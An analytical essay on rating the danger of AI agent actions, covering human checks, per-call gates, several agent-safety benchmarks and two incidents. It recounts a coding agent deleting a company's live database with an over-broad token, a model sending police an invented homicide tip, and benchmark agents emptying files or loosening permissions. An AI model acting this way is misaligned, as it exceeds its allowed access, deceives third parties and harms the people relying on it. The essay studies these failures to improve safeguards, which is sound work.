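An executor encounters the agent's mistake during ordinary work, often without knowing an agent was involved. The FDA guidance describes automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. It distinguishes the resulting errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them.

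A person carrying out an agent's instructions has a much better chance of catching a wrong instruction than a missing one. If the agent tells a technician to close the wrong valve, the technician can question the instruction and look at the valve. The calibration edit leads to a missing instruction, because the cancelled job never appears on the technician's list.

Among the executors at Glassford, an on-site operator missed the chlorine overdose on the first day, but other staff found it the next day.

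Cases like this probably make executors look worse than they are, because investigators study accidents. When a technician notices a silly work order and phones the office to have it corrected, there is no accident to investigate.

Whether an executor catches a mistake seems to depend on four things.

The person carrying out an instruction can catch a mistake in it only if they know what a correct instruction would look like. The operator at Glassford didn't know how the dosing control would respond to a lost signal. A technician who has calibrated the same analyser for years may find 90 days odd, but a contractor probably won't.

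**Time.** The executor needs enough time to check the instruction before the harm occurs. The nine weeks in the calibration example are plenty, but a technician with 12 jobs to finish by five o'clock may not spend any of that time questioning the schedule.

For a person in the chain to make an action safer, they must be able to stop work without being punished when they notice a mistake. An employee can usually ask a supervisor about the problem. Someone the agent pays per job or assigns shifts to loses money by refusing, and may have nobody to ask except the agent.

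A person is more likely to object to a harmful instruction if they know the reason for it. A technician told to skip a calibration to shorten the backlog can see grounds to object. If the instruction gives no reason, even a conscientious technician may assume that there is a good one, such as a replacement analyser due next week, and that an engineer has already thought about it.

The last of these is especially weak when an agent divides a plan among several people. If one technician gets a schedule with fewer calibrations and another gets one with fewer hand-taken samples, each could check their own schedule carefully and find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from the two reductions together.

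### How much credit to give

Supporters of a lower rating have a good case when the harm is slow. Technicians, operators and laboratory staff may come near the analyser during the nine weeks, and any of them could notice a problem that no model was set up to detect. An agent that changes a dosing setting directly gives them no such chance. A permission system that rated both actions the same would waste approvals on the safer one.

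A person in the chain may not make an action much safer, because people tend to rely on each other. Suppose a supervisor and a technician would each miss 30% of bad changes when working alone. If they work independently, 9% get past both. But if the technician trusts the supervisor's approval, and so misses 80% of the bad changes the supervisor missed, 24% get through. The supervisor may also be less careful, expecting the technician to catch mistakes.

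Military engineers are also wary of relying on people. The Department of Defense standard ranks ways to reduce a risk from most to least effective: removing the hazard by design, making the design safer, adding engineered safeguards, adding warning devices, and lastly using procedures, training, signs and protective equipment. Under the standard, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone against critical or catastrophic hazards. By that ranking, setting a fixed maximum interval in the maintenance software is better than telling supervisors to watch for long intervals.

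The sceptics are right that "a person is involved" is too vague to justify a lower rating by default. The utility should be able to name the person and state what they will see, what they should do about it and by when. The engineer who receives one question about one analyser and the technician who compares a weekly sample with the reading both meet that standard. For anyone else, the utility can follow IMDRF's suggestion for software whose failure rate nobody can estimate, which is to set the probability of failure to 1 and base the estimate on the other factors. That means rating the edit as if the supervisor will approve it and the technicians will follow the schedule.

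The utility could also measure how often its staff catch mistakes by occasionally planting a wrong change in the requests that the engineer reviews, or a wrong job in a technician's list, with somebody ready to withdraw it before it does harm. Some of these mistakes should be omissions, such as a missing calibration, because those are harder to catch. If staff caught all of 30 planted mistakes, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate for similar mistakes would be just under 10%, about low enough to match the one-in-ten failure rate that the utility assumed for its other safeguards.

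## Does the danger show in the action itself?

An engineer who reviews ten requests a week can only judge what the requests contain. Fixed lists of tools and second models are limited in the same way because they usually rate one tool call at a time. People who build these checks assume that a dangerous call looks dangerous, at least to a reader who knows what the user asked for. System analysts such as Leveson think the danger often lies in how harmless steps combine, or in the equipment around them.

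The gate builders reasonably reply that when several steps combine to do harm, blocking the last call is enough. For example, an agent that has read a secret file does no damage until it sends the contents somewhere. Waghmare and Sufi's guard on outgoing data works this way, although its extra catches all came from counting web retrieval as a leak. The reply doesn't cover the calibration edit, because the scheduling software and the dosing controller carry out the remaining steps without another call from the agent that a gate could block.

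### What the 0.8% figure measures

The most reassuring evidence for rating single calls comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers' agents. Anthropic randomly sampled nearly a million tool calls from its API, which customers' software uses to access its models. Claude rated each call using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, and judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

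The figure is a share of calls, not tasks. Suppose every task consists of 124 file edits and one email to a customer. Then only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, but every task includes one. Anthropic acknowledges that its sampling gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly.

Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published averages for groups of similar calls. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. An average can hide a rare danger. If 999 edits to maintenance records score 2 and one scores 9, the group's average is 2.007. Anthropic also left out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, which could well include the actions of a water utility.

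Claude could read what came before a call, but not what happened afterwards. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, so it couldn't tell whether two edits belonged to the same job. It also could see little of the software that customers build around its models. A person may review an action after the call, which would make it safer than it looks, or a controller may act on it, which would make it more dangerous. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests that couldn't harm anyone.

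A low share of irreversible calls is therefore reassuring about deletions and emails, but it provides little evidence about late harm from reversible changes such as the calibration edit.

### Completed tasks that did damage

*VeriHarm-Bench* uses 150 coding tasks to test whether a user can safely assume that nothing went wrong when an agent finishes the job. In one task, the agent has to write a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script twice must not add the same lines again. One agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change.

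The researchers started from 200 ordinary tasks. A language model slightly reworded each request to leave something unclear or give the agent more freedom, and wrote a test for one particular harm. Another model then attempted the task. Unless it both completed the task and did the harm, the first model could try again, up to five attempts. This produced 1,046 cases, which language models narrowed to 150 in two further judgements, using criteria such as whether the request sounded natural.

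Four stronger agents that had played no part in building the test then did the tasks.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it but did the harm | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The researchers kept only tasks that had already led another agent to do harm, so 58% is not the rate at which coding agents do damage in their ordinary work. Some of the cases are also doubtful. When three people reviewed 25 of the 150, a majority considered 21 of them valid. But each test looks for only one harm, so it misses any others.

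The results show that completing a task is poor evidence of safety, but they don't settle whether a gate could have detected the danger. In many cases it probably could have. A command that empties a file is easy to recognise, and a judge who had read the request would know that nobody wanted the file emptied. A gate could probably also have caught the agent that let every user on the computer change its scripts because the request mentioned "no access issues for teammates".

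In other cases, the danger depends on the action's surroundings. One agent backed up a project folder that contained a link to a file of passwords. The backup followed the link and copied the passwords too. The copy command looked normal, so a gate would have had to check where the link led to catch this.

The tests in *VeriHarm-Bench* check the files or settings when the run ends, after at most ten minutes, so every harm in the benchmark is present there by then. The benchmark can't include harm that a controller does nine weeks later.

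### The same call in different surroundings

*AURA-Eval*, from September 2026, changes the setting in which an agent acts. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. In the original run, the computer has a video-editing program open, and in the altered version it runs a monitor in an intensive care unit. The shutdown command can be identical in both.

Shang and colleagues treat only one of their six risk factors, the harmfulness of the direct result, as a property of the action itself. They count the other five as conditions under which the agent acts. A gate can sometimes read one of those five, the number of people or things directly affected, from a list of recipients. For the calibration edit, the direct result and the number affected are the reassuring factors, since the call changes one number in one record. The call doesn't show how much depends on the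 analyser, how vulnerable the customers are, or what state the other checks are in.

Shang and colleagues cut the recorded runs short to test whether agents take account of such conditions. Of the 211 partial runs, 157 stop where the risk first arises and 54 stop just before the agent carries out the action. The later cut tests whether an agent uses what it has found out. For instance, an agent switching off devices in a home may already have a list that includes the refrigerator and the security camera.

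They built 1,249 test cases from these, only some of which allow a safe way to do what the user asked. The leading commercial models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of the cases with a safe option and in 27% to 40% of the cases without one. For general open-weight models, the ranges were 12% to 21% and 58% to 83%. So the better models respond to context, though not reliably. But Shang and colleagues gave the model the decisive facts, whereas the facts about the chlorine analyser are in other departments' files.

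### Several hazards at once

System analysts expect combinations to cause failures that no single hazard would. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested this in a simulated world of nine apps. They took tasks that agents could often do and added four hazards, first separately and then together:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, such as a different password.
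- A record contains planted instructions.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- A call fails with an error that leaves it unclear whether the change took effect.

With all four hazards, the average share of tasks that 16 models completed fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. This mainly measures how well the agents served the user, not harm to third parties. The closest measure of such harm is "collateral", which counts irreversible effects outside the task, whoever they harm. It rose from 1.5% of runs without hazards to 20.0% with all four. But by itself, the request to change another app raised it to 25.2%, so this kind of damage didn't require a combination of hazards.

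For failures in general, the evidence on combinations is mixed. Of the failures in runs with all four hazards, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. Lia and Dipta call this an upper bound because they couldn't always observe the underlying outcome. Together, the hazards lowered the completion rate by 38.2 percentage points, less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate effects, mostly because they spoiled the same tasks.

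Retrying after an unclear error is a good example of an action whose danger doesn't show in the call. Suppose an agent sends a payment, gets an error that leaves it unclear whether the payment went through, and sends it again. The second call is correct if the first one failed, but pays twice if it succeeded. The call is the same in either case, so a gate has to check the account. Agents handled these errors wrongly in about half of the runs that contained one, and 41.3% of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate effect.

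### Finding faults before anything runs

Some developers fix the order of an agent's steps in advance, in a program called a workflow. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) look for faults in these programs before anyone uses them. One of their examples has three agents that research a question, analyse the findings and verify the analysis. The verifier always sends the work back to the analyst, so the workflow never ends. One real run with this kind of loop cost $47,000, when it should have cost less than $50. A gate that checked each call separately would have found nothing wrong.

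Their program, APSIS, works in three stages:

1. It translates the workflow's code into a diagram of steps, connections and shared data.
2. It adds labels for how each part behaves, such as which inputs a step needs and what happens if two steps write to the same place.
3. It compares the result with patterns for known kinds of fault and reports the step responsible.

To find those patterns, Chen, Li and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from 13 tools for building workflows, and classified 783 of them as workflow bugs. About a quarter of the bugs are visible in the workflow's layout, meaning its steps and the connections between them. The rest depend on what the steps do. For example, two agents working in parallel may save their results under the same name, so that one result silently replaces the other, even though the diagram and each agent's work look fine.

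In a test on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, APSIS found 84% of the bugs (its recall), and 91% of its reports were right (its precision). If each faulty workflow has one bug, it found about 113, missed about 22 and raised about 11 false alarms. It took an average of 0.7 seconds per workflow in the test. It also found 36 previously unreported bugs in real workflows.

This strongly supports the view that danger can arise between steps. The 16% miss rate is misleadingly low, though, because the researchers counted a fault as a workflow bug only if it left a sign in the workflow's code. APSIS also needs a workflow to analyse, but the utility's agent chooses its own next step, so there is little to analyse in advance. The dosing controller would not be part of the agent's code anyway.

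### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing.

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud company. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the most detailed account of the deletion request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a token, a kind of digital key, which was on the user's computer and gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to ask Railway to delete a storage volume, apparently as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

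| Fact | Could a reader see it in the call? |
|---|---|
| The request deletes a storage volume | Yes, the command is called "volumeDelete" |
| The volume holds the live database | No, the call has only an identification number |
| The volume's backups will disappear from view as well | No |
| The deletion is immediate, although Railway's dashboard allows 48 hours to undo one | No, but Railway's documentation covers it |
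| Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site | No |

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. But Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since recovered all the data. The recovery took 30 minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

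Even Railway's staff gave different impressions of whether such a deletion could be undone. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about a deletion on April 13, an employee told another customer that the same command deletes a volume immediately and permanently. A careful rater would have called the action irreversible. That turned out to be too pessimistic, but it was the right rating at the time because PocketOS had no reason to count on a backup it didn't know about.

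A fixed list would have rated this command correctly, since permanent destruction is the easiest class to recognise. However, the agent sent the request from a general command line rather than a tool with "delete" in its description, so the list would have helped only if it also required approval for the command line. A second model that read the command would probably have blocked it, because the user had asked for work on the staging environment, not a deletion.

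Limiting the token's access would have prevented the deletion without any rating of the action's danger. A token for one project, or for the staging environment alone, could not have deleted the live volume. Railway has also extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. This delay would have given PocketOS enough time to recover the volume, because its customers noticed the loss at once. It would not help a company that deletes a volume it needs only for its annual accounts, because the company would not notice within 48 hours.

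Chen, Li and colleagues also use this case and blame the excessive access and the lack of human confirmation. Their diagnosis is convincing, but it doesn't show that APSIS would have caught the problem, because a coding agent that improvises has no fixed workflow.

### The false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened during a test in which the model had to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on the police's site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips.

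Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case in October. According to the excerpt in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The web page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms.

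More of the danger was visible here than in the database deletion. The text and the address showed that a claim about a murder was going to the police, and anyone who knew that the writer was an AI model could see that the claim was false. But if the agent filled in the form and pressed the button in separate calls, the last call may have shown only a click, and a gate would have needed the earlier steps as well.

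Nobody could foresee what the recipients would do. A detective might have spent days on the tip, or questioned somebody because of it. In fact the site marked the message as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic had no control over that filter and could not have counted on it.

Stanford's list requires approval for all external communications, so it would have given the action the correct rating. Anthropic's instructions were also a kind of list, but they named what was forbidden and allowed everything else. A second model might have made the same mistake if it had only checked whether the action was within the task, because the task was to invent tasks and do them. A model asked to forecast the consequences would probably have done better, since it is common knowledge that police follow up tips.

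STPA would also have suited this case, because it can start with the people who might be harmed, including those who never use the agent. In the calendar case these were the colleagues who received the email, and here they would include the victim's family. The simplest protection is to limit what the agent can do. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

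The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. If the tip had got through the filter, a detective could have acted on it long before anyone withdrew it.

### Which harms reach the records

People who design gates naturally learn from past incidents, so it matters which incidents get recorded. A case normally reaches a public database only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to an agent and publishes it:

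share recorded = P(noticed) × P(traced, if noticed) × P(published, if traced)

Suppose agents cause 1,000 fast harms and 1,000 slow ones. Using made-up numbers, say people notice 90% of the fast harms, trace 80% of those and publish 20% of what they trace, so 144 reach the records. If the same percentages for slow harms are 50%, 10% and 20%, only ten do. A designer who assumed the records were representative would conclude that fast harm is about 14 times as common.

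The two incidents fit this pattern. PocketOS's customers depended on its database every day, and Crane had the agent's log to show what had happened. An entry appeared in the OECD's incident monitor within days. The false tip sat in a spam folder for almost 12 weeks, and the police found it only because Anthropic told them where to look. A company with no interest in studying its agents might never have searched.

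Records can also go out of date. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still reports "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. An entry written in the first few days will miss any later recovery as well as any later harm.

Two cases are too few to show how large the bias is. The records may also contain little slow harm because agents haven't caused much of it yet. So much of their work has been coding, where mistakes tend to show quickly. The records alone can't show whether slow harm is rare or untraced.

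Slow harm can be traced. Investigators linked the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 to maintenance intervals that the airline had extended years before, and Scotland's water regulator found the shutdown levels that staff at Alligin had lowered and forgotten. In both cases, an official body had a duty to investigate and could see the maintenance history.

Such bodies could reduce the bias by starting from the harm and asking who or what last changed each setting that contributed to it. At the water utility, this would identify the agent only if the maintenance software records the agent's edits under its own name rather than the name of the employee whose account it used.
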